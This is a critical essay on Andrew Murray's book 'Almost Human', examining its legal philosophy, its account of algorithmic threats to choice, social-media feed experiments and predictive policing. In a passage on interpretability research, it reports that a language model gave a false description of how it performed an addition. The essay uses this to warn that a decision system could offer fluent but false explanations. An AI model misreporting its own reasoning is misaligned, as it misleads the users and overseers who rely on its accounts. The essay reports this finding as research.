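# Andrew Murray's "Almost Human: Law and Human Agency in the Time of Artificial Intelligence"

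## The book, its reception and its account of law

*Almost Human* (2021) is a short book by Andrew Murray, a professor of law at the London School of Economics, about how artificial intelligence affects law. Murray argues that law depends on human agency, people's capacity to act independently and make free choices. He thinks algorithms weaken that capacity through datafication, which reduces the world's complexity to data values that a machine can process. His remedy is binding international law. Governments and companies had so far put most of their effort into AI ethics, but Murray considers ethical codes too weak.

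The book began as the sixth Annual T.M.C. Asser Lecture, which Murray gave on 26 November 2020. Every year the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, invites a scholar to reflect on "the condition of society", as Klonowska (2024) puts it in *Rethinking Community in a Divided World*. Murray spoke online because of the pandemic, to more than 500 people according to the institute's *Watch a recording of the 6th Annual T.M.C. Asser Lecture* (2020). T.M.C. Asser Press lists the printed version under July 2021, at ten euros or as a free download. It has about 70 pages, including 42 for the lecture and a foreword by Janne Nijman, who was the institute's academic director when Murray spoke. In five parts, Murray discusses the nature of law, then datafication and its effect on choice, works through examples including predictive policing and drone strikes, and ends with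 the case for international regulation.

Murray came to this subject from technology law. He wrote *The Regulation of Cyberspace* (2007) and a textbook, *Information Technology Law*, which reached its fourth edition in 2019. In 2018 and 2019 he was specialist adviser to a House of Lords committee for its inquiry "Regulating in a Digital World". He opens the lecture with legal philosophy to support an argument about regulation, and he has to cover it quickly, going from Plato to Ronald Dworkin in the first part of a 42-page text.

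### Who responded

No law journal appears to have reviewed the book. Most of the responses to it came from the Asser Institute, which had invited Murray to lecture. Nijman's foreword is an endorsement from the host. Two interviews appeared before the lecture. In one, Murray told Caroline de Gruyter, for the Dutch newspaper NRC, that AI "takes away our brains and our ability to weigh things", in the English version published by the Asser Institute (2020). The longer interview, *The Time has Come for International Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on the international law blog Opinio Juris the day before the lecture. In it, van den Meerssche (2020), who was also a researcher at the Asser Institute, asked Murray some hard questions, including whether technology has not always shaped human choice.

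The closest thing to a critical review is a blog post by Taylor Woodcock, a doctoral researcher, which the Asser Institute (2021) published on its site in January. Woodcock thought that lawyers should first work out how far existing international law already presupposes human agency, and that Murray had skipped this step. But the post was a response to the lecture and the Opinio Juris interview, and it appeared half a year before the book.

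There is little sign of a response to the book after its publication. Klonowska names Murray in a list of past speakers, and a blog on private law theory reprinted the abstract without comment. Other scholars may well cite the book in their footnotes, but citations alone would not amount to an assessment of it. Anyone who wants to test the argument has to rely mostly on the literature that Murray builds on, which for his first premise is legal philosophy.

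### From natural law to Dworkin

The first premise is that human beings make law. Murray reaches it through the main schools of legal thought, starting with natural law, the view that law rests on moral values found in human nature, reason or God, which he represents with Plato, Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Plato thought good laws express reason. Aristotle distinguished what is just by nature, and therefore just everywhere, from what is just only because a community has decided it, such as the price of a prisoner's ransom. Aquinas worked out the fullest system in the thirteenth century. He held that God governs the world by an eternal law, that people grasp part of it through their reason, and that rulers derive human laws from that part. He considered any command that contradicts that part a corruption of law.

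John Austin, an English jurist, gave a different account in 1832. He defined a law in the strict sense as a command, backed by a threat of punishment, from a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody else. This is an early form of legal positivism, the view that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as who enacted it, and not on its moral merit.

H.L.A. Hart kept the separation of law and morality but rejected the idea that law rests on a sovereign's commands. He argued in 1961 that commands and habits cannot explain why a new king's first order is law before anyone has formed a habit of obeying him. Nor can they explain rules that carry no threat, such as those for making a valid will. Hart instead proposed the rule of recognition, a practice, shared by a system's officials, of accepting certain sources as law. In Britain that practice includes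 treating whatever Parliament enacts as valid. The rule of recognition exists because officials follow it, so nobody had to enact it.

Hart's best-known quarrel was with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and Nazi law was the test case. The German jurist Gustav Radbruch had argued after the war that a sufficiently unjust statute loses its claim to be law. Fuller taught Radbruch's essay at Harvard, where it quickly became central to the dispute, according to Bernstein in *Rule of Law*. Hart held that wicked statutes had still been law, and that it was more honest to call them wicked law than to deny it. Fuller replied that law has an "inner morality", and that a regime ruling by secret or retroactive decrees has partly failed to make law. He set out eight principles, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron lists as generality, publicity, prospectivity, intelligibility, consistency,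 practicability, stability and congruence, meaning that officials actually apply the rules they have announced. All eight concern how a ruler makes and applies rules. Fuller rejected the idea that morality sets necessary limits on what the rules may contain, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Law* points out, and in this he differs from Aquinas.

Dworkin, the last in Murray's line, criticized Hart on different grounds. He observed that when the rules run out in hard cases, judges look beyond them. In 1889 a New York court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills contained no such exception, but the court reasoned that no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that law includes such principles as well as enacted rules. A judge finds these principles by looking for the interpretation that fits past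 decisions and also shows them in their best moral light.

Murray concludes from this survey that since the nineteenth century every school has treated law as a human product. He made much the same point to van den Meerssche, saying that interpretivists, realists and positivists would all agree that people construct law out of their knowledge, experience and communication.

Put that loosely, the claim is hard to dispute, and even modern natural lawyers can accept it. John Finnis, who revived the tradition in 1980, accepts that an unjust statute can be legally valid, though it does not oblige people in the fullest sense and is "not fully law", in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary. The claim also fits much of what came before the nineteenth century, since Aquinas too thought that rulers make human law and must choose for themselves much of what natural law leaves open, such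 as the penalty for a given crime. The schools disagree mainly about what gives human laws their authority, and have never disagreed much about who writes them. But the loose claim gives Murray little support. His argument only works if damage to free choice is damage to law, so he needs law to depend on choice in some stronger way.

Murray's survey gets Dworkin wrong by treating interpretivism as a branch of legal realism and as a theory that does not focus on morality. Legal realists hold, roughly, that law is what courts actually do, and that a judge's background or sense of fairness often explains a decision better than the official rules can. Dworkin shares their interest in judges, but he thought that even a hard case usually has a right answer, that a court can get it wrong, and that finding it takes moral reasoning. Few philosophers of law have given morality a more central role.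 (In the interview Murray lists interpretivists and realists separately, which is better.) The error matters because, of the theorists on the list, Dworkin fits the premise worst. If the right answer in a case is already law before any judge has seen it, some law exists that nobody has chosen.

### Is law "consciously created"?

The stronger premise comes from Jeremy Webber, a Canadian legal theorist. Murray quotes his claim that law is "consciously created" and adds that it is the distillation of the collective agency of a society, group or culture.

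The quotation is from Webber's (2006) article *Legal Pluralism and Human Agency*, which has a rather different target. Legal pluralists study the norms that develop outside the state, in workplaces, trades or indigenous communities. Webber has learned a lot from them but thinks that many write as though such norms simply emerged from people's dealings with one another, without anyone deciding anything. He replies that people create informal law just as consciously as they create statutes, though he calls the point, stated so baldly, "unremarkable". His main claim is that people disagree about nearly every norm once it gets specific, and that law exists only where they have some way of settling on one answer despite the disagreement.

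Webber adapts an illustration from the philosopher Jeffrey Stout, a game of football without a referee. Some players want to forbid kicking at shins. Others like the game rough, and Webber remembers schoolmates who took pride in a good hack. The players can't settle which rule holds by playing on, so they have to argue it out. In the end some give way, or some leave and start another game. Those who give way usually haven't changed their minds, but acquiesce because they would rather have a game than none. For Webber, this moment, when a group fixes a common position while the disagreement continues, is the essence of law.

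Webber's account of law is much less harmonious than Murray's phrase "distillation of collective agency", which suggests that lawmakers turn a community's shared will into law. Webber describes norms as to some extent partial and nonconsensual, imposed on people who would have chosen otherwise. The second half of Murray's sentence is his own, and the first half does not support it. Murray could have made more use of Webber, who argues that a legal order deserves respect more for its practice of deliberating and deciding than for any fixed stock of norms. On that view, the concern with any new technology is whether people can still argue over a rule and then settle the argument in a way the losers will accept. That concern is narrower and easier to defend than a concern about losing a collective will.

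Fuller and Webber both find human agency in customary law, which might otherwise seem a counterexample to conscious creation because no one sits down to write it. Fuller defined customary law as law that comes from no official enactment and owes its force to the way people behave toward one another. He objected to comparing it to a path across a field, which forms because people happen to walk along the same line. People who follow a custom see what it is good for and count on others to follow it too. Webber (2009), in *The Grammar of Customary Law*, goes further than Fuller and argues that all law is customary at bottom, since even a statute gets its meaning from the practices around it. But he calls it an error to think that customary norms emerge without human agency, because someone has to specify which norm counts, whether a council of elders or a person whose assertion nobody contests.

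The common law is harder to fit into this account. English judges used to say that they discovered it rather than made it, an idea lawyers now routinely ridicule. Webber thinks the idea still has some merit, because few judges believe they may simply turn their personal opinions into law, and nearly all feel bound to draw on the existing body of law as a whole. The law of negligence shows the difficulty. In 1932 the House of Lords decided that a manufacturer of ginger beer owed a duty of care to the woman who drank it, and later judges extended the principle to careless advice and much else. Each made a conscious decision about one dispute, but nobody decided to create the modern law of negligence. Hart's rule of recognition is similar, in that officials maintain the practice together without having adopted it on any particular day.

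So law is often not "consciously created" as a whole, even though the steps that produce it are. *What is a Critical Legal Pluralism?* (Kleinhans and Macdonald, 1997) rejects even the wording, attributing the belief that law is essentially an explicit creation of human agency to "lawyerly hubris". Webber replies that critical pluralists stop too early, at the many norms people assert, and leave out the social process that turns one of those assertions into law. I see no reason in that exchange to give up the idea that law needs human agents, but it does count against Murray's claim that every modern school agrees on how law comes about.

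### The rule of law as human choice

Murray then makes the bolder claim that the rule of law is collective agency at its most concentrated, "the clear spirit of human choice in the purest form". Most writers on the rule of law start instead from power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, the basic demand is that people in authority act within a framework of established public norms and not arbitrarily. Krygier, in *Rule of Law (and Rechtsstaat)*, finds that every version of the idea concerns the relation between law and the exercise of power. Fuller's eight principles fit this pattern because each rules out something a ruler might like to do.

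Joseph Raz, whose account of autonomy Murray relies on elsewhere in the lecture, poses the most difficulty for him here. Raz insisted that the rule of law is distinct from democracy, human rights and social justice. For him, it requires that people can find out what the law is and guide their conduct by it, which calls for clear, stable and prospective rules and for independent courts. He accepted that an undemocratic regime could in principle meet these requirements better than a democracy. Such a regime would have the rule of law with very little collective choice behind it. Collective choice can also violate the rule of law. If a whole population votes freely to punish one named person for something that was legal when he did it, the decision is clearly a collective choice, but it breaks Fuller's first and third principles.

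Part of the trouble may be that Murray describes an ideal as if it were a fact. In the lecture's abstract, the rule of law *is* the distillation of human choice. In the interview with van den Meerssche, he said that it *should be* the distillation of a society's common values, admitted that he was probably in a minority, and complained that commercial interests had captured much of the law in western democracies. He called this going back to Austin "without the authority element". But little of Austin's theory remains without authority, and Austin insisted that a law's existence does not depend on its merit. The wish that law should reflect shared values is closer to the natural lawyers, or to Dworkin. Webber warns in the same 2006 article that legal scholars often blur descriptive and "hortatory" talk about law, and Murray's use of the rule of law is a fair example.

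Fuller and Raz, the two writers who cause Murray the most difficulty, offer a better way to connect the rule of law to agency. Fuller thought that governing by public, intelligible rules treats people as responsible agents who can understand a rule and answer for breaking it. Raz thought that stable law respects people's autonomy because it lets them plan their lives. On both accounts, the limits on power come first, and they protect individual choice. An official who decides a benefit claim by a standard that the claimant cannot find out, and that changes from month to month, violates publicity and stability whether or not a computer is involved.

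## Whether algorithms take away human choice

Murray's case against algorithms starts with datafication, the conversion of facts into data a computer can process, which happens before a machine makes any decision. A bank that records a customer's income, age and postcode has such data, but it has lost most of what a manager might learn by talking to her. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who popularised the word in 2013, mostly welcomed datafication because it makes facts easy to count and compare. Murray worries about the information that is lost. Talking to van den Meerssche, he did not reject using AI to clear court backlogs, but he found it "slightly dehumanizing" to reduce the parties to data points.

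How much the loss matters depends on how much of the decision people hand over. Murray distinguishes three levels. In assisted decision-making, software makes suggestions and a person chooses, as when Netflix recommends films. In supplementary decision-making, software takes over part of the decision, as when a driver picks the destination and a navigation app picks the route. In autonomous decision-making, software decides and acts by itself. Gal (2017), in *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice*, mentions a washing machine from Samsung and IBM that orders more detergent when it runs low.

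Murray first set out the grades in his inaugural lecture, five years before the Asser Lecture. LSE's announcement of it, *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2015), described sentient machines as arriving "quickly". The argument in the Asser Lecture doesn't depend on machines being sentient, or even very autonomous, because Murray is mainly concerned with the first two grades, where a person still appears to be choosing. In practice these two grades overlap, because many drivers never look at the second-best route.

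### Why choice matters

Michal Gal, a law professor at the University of Haifa, gives three reasons for valuing choice, and delegating decisions to algorithms affects each of them differently. The first is efficiency. People usually know what they want, so letting them choose tends to get it for them. Algorithms often do better than their users at this, because they compare more products faster and at lower cost. But Gal suggests that the ability to decide may weaken without use. Someone who delegates every small decision could get worse at the large ones, and Gal asks whether there should be a minimum age for using algorithmic assistants.

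Gal's second reason is psychological: people form an identity and a sense of responsibility partly through what they choose. But choice is also a burden, and someone facing too many options may be glad to give it up. The third reason is liberty. In the liberal tradition, running one's own life has value even when someone else would run it better. Gal wonders how far this value extends to smaller decisions. Perhaps a person can leave the details of her life to others, provided she keeps the major decisions, such as whom to marry and how to vote.

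Gal also argues that handing a decision to an algorithm is itself a choice, which she calls the choice paradox. Murray largely accepts this. He told van den Meerssche that if people are happy to give up some autonomy to AI, it is "absolutely fine with me", as long as they know what they are doing and the law regulates it properly. But Gal (2018), in *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice*, worries that an assistant may satisfy a person's present preferences very efficiently while weakening their ability to form new ones. Murray's answer does not resolve this worry, because knowing about the assistant would not necessarily prevent the weakening.

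Murray takes his test of when a choice is free from Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which sets three conditions for an autonomous life. A person needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Murray thinks algorithms mainly threaten independence.

John Danaher (2019), a legal scholar in Galway, had already applied the same test in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* and reached a more mixed result. He doubts that digital assistants do much harm to people's ability to plan, since an assistant is only useful to someone who already has plans. Filtering can reduce options, but it can also make them usable, because nobody can choose well from ten million films in random order. He too thinks independence is most at risk, but he thinks the answer varies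 from tool to tool and gives no verdict on algorithms in general.

### Four ways to lose a choice

Murray calls an algorithm's effect internal when it shapes the choices the algorithm offers a person, and external when the algorithm makes a decision about her. Either kind can be positive, where the problem comes from what the algorithm includes, or negative, where it comes from what the algorithm leaves out. The book illustrates internal effects with a restaurant search and external effects with a bank loan application.

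| | By what it includes | By what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices offered to a person** | The search presents restaurants according to values that the diner cannot see | Other restaurants disappear before the diner sees the list |
| **Decisions made about a person** | "Do you smoke?" allows only yes or no | A course in money management has no box, so it cannot count in the applicant's favour |

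The loan is the better example. Someone who gave up smoking last month, or who smokes only at weddings, has to give a slightly false answer. The missing box causes a different harm, because the applicant has evidence that she will repay but cannot submit it. The bank could fix the first problem with a more detailed question, but it would discover the second only by asking applicants what the form had left out.

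In the restaurant search, the two columns describe nearly the same thing, because choosing ten restaurants to list also means leaving out all the others.

The second row has a bigger problem. Murray says that all four effects bear particularly on freedom from coercion, but a bank that turns down a loan on poor evidence has treated the applicant unfairly without coercing or manipulating her. It may also have deprived her of an important option, such as starting a business. That comes under Raz's second condition, if it comes under any of them. Profiling can lead to coercion, but only through a further step. Danaher's example is an insurer that offers cheaper cover to drivers who accept monitoring. If enough drivers accept, refusing becomes expensive, and the offer turns into something close to a threat.

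### When filtering becomes manipulation

Every library catalogue filters too. Librarians decide which books to buy and which subject headings to put them under, and few readers know how they decide. A reader who searches under one heading will miss the books under another. Both of Murray's internal categories apply here, since values the reader cannot observe limit her choices and some choices are removed before she looks, yet hardly anyone would say the library had manipulated her.

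One explanation is Raz's view that coercion takes options away, whereas manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Leaving something out does neither unless it serves to distort the person's judgement, as when a salesman hides the cheaper model. Raz also does not require that people have as many options as possible, only that their options be adequate. His example of someone without adequate options is a man trapped in a pit with enough food, whose only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat and when to sleep. A diner who sees ten restaurants out of two hundred does not lack adequate options in this way.

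Murray's grid describes filtering in general, but filtering counts as a loss of autonomy only if some further condition is met. Danaher borrows one possible condition from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who coined the word "hypernudge". An ordinary nudge is a fixed arrangement that makes one option easier to take, such as healthy food at eye level in a canteen. A hypernudge learns from each person's behaviour and keeps rearranging the options for that person, usually without their noticing. A restaurant search would be manipulative in Raz's sense if it put the places paying commission at the top at the hour when a particular diner tends to stop comparing. The library and many algorithms don't do this.

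Danaher's other candidate is micro-domination, an idea he takes from the philosopher Tom O'Shea's work on disability. When people depend on carers for getting up, washing and eating, others make many small decisions for them. Each is too minor to take to court, but together they govern much of these people's lives. Danaher thinks a network of algorithmic tools could have a similar effect. He cites Janet Vertesi, a sociologist who tried to hide her pregnancy from online advertisers. She had to keep the news off social media and avoid paying by card for anything related to the baby, and her precautions looked like possible criminal activity. This is a more convincing threat to independence than an incomplete list of restaurants, but the threat depends on who holds the data and what they can do with it, and Murray's four categories leave out both.

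### Tools have always shaped choice

In the interview, van den Meerssche put to Murray an objection from science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. Scholars in the field have long argued that people always act through tools, and that these tools shape what people can do and even what they think of doing, as a printed map influences a traveller's route. If technology has always shaped human choice, it is hard to see what AI has taken away.

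Murray agreed that all technology limits autonomy, but replied that machine learning differs in its "knowability". People can examine how radio or broadcasting works and decide how far to rely on it. With machine learning, he said, nobody can know which data the system is using or how it combines them, and after two or three rounds of learning even the programmers cannot say with certainty how it reaches a yes or no. He called AI "the first product that we don't understand" to reach the market.

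That last claim is wrong. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they produce unconsciousness. Murray also overstates how much these systems change in use. He says the dataset changes with every decision, but developers usually train a model, fix its internal values and then release it. Backpropagation, which he mentions, adjusts those values during training. His description fits social media feeds, which companies update constantly, better than a typical lending model.

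Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models, also shows that "impossible to know" is too strong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, internal features representing Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that they had found a real step in the calculation and not just a plausible story about it.

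But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. It used two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out the last digit, but when asked, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. An applicant who asked such a system why it had turned her down could therefore get a fluent but false explanation. Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that tracks how closely each keeps to its usual assistant character, and they reduced harmful replies by limiting drift along it. That helps developers, but it doesn't tell a user why she got a particular answer.

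Murray's reply therefore holds in a weaker form. Specialists can, with considerable effort, know some things about how these systems work, but the people affected can usually know very little. This is hard to fix because of the transparency paradox, which Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about in connection with privacy notices. A notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, and nobody will read one that contains them all. In the interview, Murray describes the paradox as a problem of constantly changing data, which is a different difficulty. The original version supports him better because progress in interpretability does not remove it. Even a complete and accurate trace of a large model's calculation would not help someone decide whether to appeal.

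But this does little to support the loan example. A form with a crude question and a missing box is easy to understand, and the applicant can see what is wrong with it. Many lenders still use scorecards that simply add points for each answer. Datafication and opacity are separate complaints, and addressing one may make the other worse. A bank that wanted a fuller picture of its customers could collect thousands of variables and end up with a model that nobody can follow.

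Danaher is not persuaded that the concentration of power in a few technology companies is new, because the Catholic Church once shaped the choices of many Europeans from birth to death. He finds the speed and scale of algorithmic systems a more convincing difference. People can often notice another person's interference and resist it, but they have difficulty resisting a system that adjusts faster than they can follow. This answer to van den Meerssche's objection is better than Murray's because it would hold even if every algorithm were open to inspection.

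Murray accepts that it "may be objectively true" that algorithms, by making a complex world manageable, give people more options than they would otherwise have, but he thinks people cannot tell what they are giving up in return. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that they have fewer options, because someone who cannot compare her options with and without the algorithm cannot know whether she has gained or lost any.

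### From private choice to law-making

Murray's first premise is that law is a human product, but he still has to show that weaker individual choice makes for weaker law. He argues that lawmakers, judges, campaigners and researchers learn about the world partly through algorithms that select what they see, and that this information shapes their idea of what the law should do. His main illustration is the filter bubble, in which a social media feed keeps showing people what they already like. He told van den Meerssche that a populist with a little money could seed a story on Facebook and let the algorithm amplify it, until voters elected the populist or came to believe that a fair election had been stolen.

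Academics working with Meta have since tested parts of Murray's account on a large scale by changing what consenting users saw around the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for three months for some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes and knowledge did not change measurably. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what Murray's account would predict. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble directly by cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for a sample drawn from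 23,000 users. They found no significant effect on any of eight measures of attitude.

Both experiments have limits. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the ordinary ranking may have shown less of it than usual. Changing one person's feed for three months also cannot show how years of ranked feeds have affected a whole country, including that person's friends and newspapers.

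*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) later found that the ranking of posts on X, formerly Twitter, affected how users felt about the other party. For ten days in 2024, the researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users without the company's cooperation. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

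*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to supporting Murray. In 2023 the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions on several questions, including policy priorities and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, though their party allegiance did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

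This result does not fit the filter bubble well, because the feed shifted people's views instead of confirming them. But it fits Murray's broader concern about hidden values in a ranking, and Gal's about how preferences form. Nobody forced these users to follow anyone, yet the ranking changed which accounts they chose, and the change remained after the ranking ended.

Even so, a shift in opinion does not in itself damage law. Preachers and newspaper owners swayed voters long before computers, and the statutes that followed were still human choices. Murray has a stronger case with voters who falsely believe that an election was fraudulent. If law-making depends on the losers accepting decisions they opposed, as Webber argued, then such a belief directly undermines it. But the evidence here is thin. In an experiment with some 35,000 users, reported in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram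 on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) paid some users to leave the platforms for six weeks before the vote. The effect on whether people thought the election legitimate was close to zero. However, the six weeks ended around election day, before the campaign to overturn the result reached its height. None of these experiments covered legislators or judges, whose information matters most directly to Murray's argument.

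"Almost Human" nevertheless asserts that AI's "very existence and use" undermines the rule of law, a claim that would have to apply even to spam filters. Murray made a more careful claim in the interview, and the evidence supports it much better. He said he was not claiming that AI would definitely undermine the rule of law, only that people need to understand what it means when something else selects their information for them.

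### Other accounts of the person

Some legal scholars share Murray's alarm about algorithmic sorting but don't want to defend the autonomous individual against it. One of their main examples is border control. The European Union designed its travel authorisation system, ETIAS, to compare visa-free travellers with risk indicators derived from patterns in past data. The system may place a traveller in a risky group because of a combination of traits that no law names and that she doesn't know she shares with anyone. A liberal critic would object that this fails to treat her as a self-governing person, but these more radical scholars distrust that ideal. They follow the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Europeans defined the rational, sovereign human being through colonial rule, by contrast with the people they denied that status.

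On this view, restoring "human agency" would restore a standard that always excluded many people, and correcting a biased system may extend its reach. A face-recognition system trained on more dark-skinned faces makes fewer mistakes, but it also becomes better at tracking people who might prefer to go unseen. These critics look instead to the Martinican poet Édouard Glissant, who claimed a "right to opacity", meaning a right not to be made transparent or measured against other people's norms. They have said little about how a court or a border agency would apply it. The right also suits some cases much better than others. Murray's loan applicant, for example, wants the bank to know more about her, and opacity would leave her without the loan.

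In *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, Sue Anne Teo (2025), a human rights researcher at Lund University, keeps the idea of agency but changes the account of the person who has it. She draws on the philosopher Carol Gould, who holds that freedom takes more than being left alone. In Gould's view, people develop their abilities through relations with others, and they need social and material conditions, such as education and work, to act on their choices. Teo argues that human rights law already assumes this view of the person, and that AI tends to "atomise" people by cutting them off from the setting in which they can act.

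She describes three ways this happens. Systems group people by similarities in their data, for purposes those people did not choose and have little say in. Systems built to optimise favour whatever a computer can handle, so questions of justice, on which people reasonably disagree, become questions about fair data. AI can also erode the conditions for moral agency by shaping what people come to know. The first two overlap with Murray's datafication, but the third gives Murray something that Raz's test doesn't, because it makes an individual's choice depend on what that person shares with others.

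Murray's loan applicant faces the form alone, and a better form would solve her problem. On Teo's account, she has a further difficulty because the bank has judged her by her resemblance to strangers. She may never learn that there was a pattern to dispute unless she can find some of them and compare their refusals with hers.

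## The main examples: predictive policing and drone strikes

Murray's two most serious examples are police patrols and drone strikes. In both, software selects a target, and a police officer or drone operator still decides whether to act on it. These examples test the claim about human choice better than a restaurant search does, because much more depends on whether the person is really deciding.

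### The feedback loop in Oakland

American police departments used PredPol, a program that predicted where crime was likely. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted it from a model of earthquake aftershocks. It used the type, place and time of past crimes to mark boxes 500 feet square on a map for officers to visit during a shift.

Critics feared that predictive policing software would create a feedback loop. Police records contain only the crimes that police learn about. If officers have spent more time in one district, they will have recorded more offences there, so the software sends them back. They find more offences, which make the forecast seem right and go into the next one. A district with just as much crime but few patrols produces few records, so the software doesn't send officers there.

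Murray relies on a test of this idea, Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). Lum and Isaac chose illegal drug use because they could estimate the offences that police never hear about. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a 2011 federal health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's, and compared these estimates with the police department's drug arrests in 2010. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, at similar rates across racial groups. But the arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two mostly poor and non-white areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

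Lum and Isaac next ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, made a forecast for every day of 2011, and counted how often the algorithm picked out each part of the city. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at one and a half times the white rate.

The disparity in that finding came entirely from the existing records, not from a feedback loop, because Lum and Isaac assumed at this stage that extra patrols would not turn up extra crime. They tested the loop in a separate simulation. Whenever the algorithm flagged a place, they added 20 per cent to the crimes observed there and fed the new figure into later forecasts. The predicted gap between flagged places and the rest kept growing. A loop therefore follows if patrols uncover more crime, but the 20 per cent was an assumption, and Oakland police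 had never used these forecasts on patrol.

Murray also gets the order of events in Oakland wrong, since the city turned PredPol down before Lum and Isaac published their study. His own source, Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, describes how it happened. Tim Birch, the police department's head of research, had persuaded the mayor to set aside $150,000 for the software. Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, argued that it would burden certain neighbourhoods most and lose the police the public's trust. Birch came to agree and withdrew the request in April 2015, eighteen months before the study came out. The true story suits a book about human agency, because two officials who knew the city argued about the software and decided against it.

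### PredPol as sold

According to Murray, PredPol's designers had removed drug enforcement data from the system. If so, Lum and Isaac tested the algorithm on a kind of data that the company excluded.

PredPol did not always exclude drug crime. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) quotes a company email from July 2012 that lists drug crime among the crimes PredPol predicts. The chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that the company later advised against predicting drug crime but left the choice to each police department. Four of the 38 agencies The Markup examined predicted drug crimes anyway. Lum and Isaac's result is directly relevant to those four. For the others, it shows that the algorithm reproduces any bias in the records,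 but not how biased their records of burglary and car theft were.

Those records may be less biased, and the feedback loop weaker, because people whose house has been burgled will often call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby. MacDonald himself made this defence. But The Markup found 5.9 million PredPol forecasts on an unsecured server, and the fewer white residents an area had, the more crime the software predicted there. Some neighbourhoods went years without a forecast, while a few had more than 11,000. One likely reason is that some victims go to the police more often than others. Federal surveys have repeatedly found that white victims report violent crime less often than Black or Latino victims, so leaving out drug arrests does not make the data neutral.

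It is unclear how much of the pattern is bias. MacDonald said that the forecasts followed reported crime and protected the people most at risk, but for burglary nobody has a local count of unreported offences to check this against. PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. But in 2018 a team led by one of the founders calculated that in Indianapolis the software would have sent two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents as to white residents. The Markup (2021) reports in a companion article on its methods that the team found a way to reduce the gap, which made the forecasts somewhat less accurate, and that the company did not adopt it.

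The Los Angeles comparison makes it hard to blame the algorithm alone, since police chiefs were sending officers to the same neighbourhoods long before they had software. Lum and Isaac accept this, but they object that people could expect a chief to justify the decision, whereas a computer moves it into a system presented as scientific and race-neutral. This objection is close to Murray's concern, and it applies even if the software is no more biased than the chief.

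PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) had by then checked 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Most of the forecasts were bound to fail because the software issued about 80 a day in a city where people never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. Another company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction code. SoundThinking (2025) claimed in a press release that the number of customers for its own patrol software more than doubled in 2024.

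Plainfield's police said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. In Elgin, Illinois, the police chief wrote that officers "routinely question the prediction method". A forecast that officers ignore wastes money, but it cannot start a feedback loop or take decisions away from them. Murray's argument depends on people deferring to the machine, which drone operators have more reason to do than police officers.

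### The person who approves the strike

Debates about autonomous weapons usually distinguish three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with some guns that defend warships against missiles. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without either safeguard.

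Murray would ban fully autonomous weapons, although he remarked to van den Meerssche that "that horse bolted the day we buried the first landmine". He thinks the attention they get is misplaced, because militaries already use the other two kinds and reassure themselves that a person is involved. He cares about who, or what, selected the information that person acts on.

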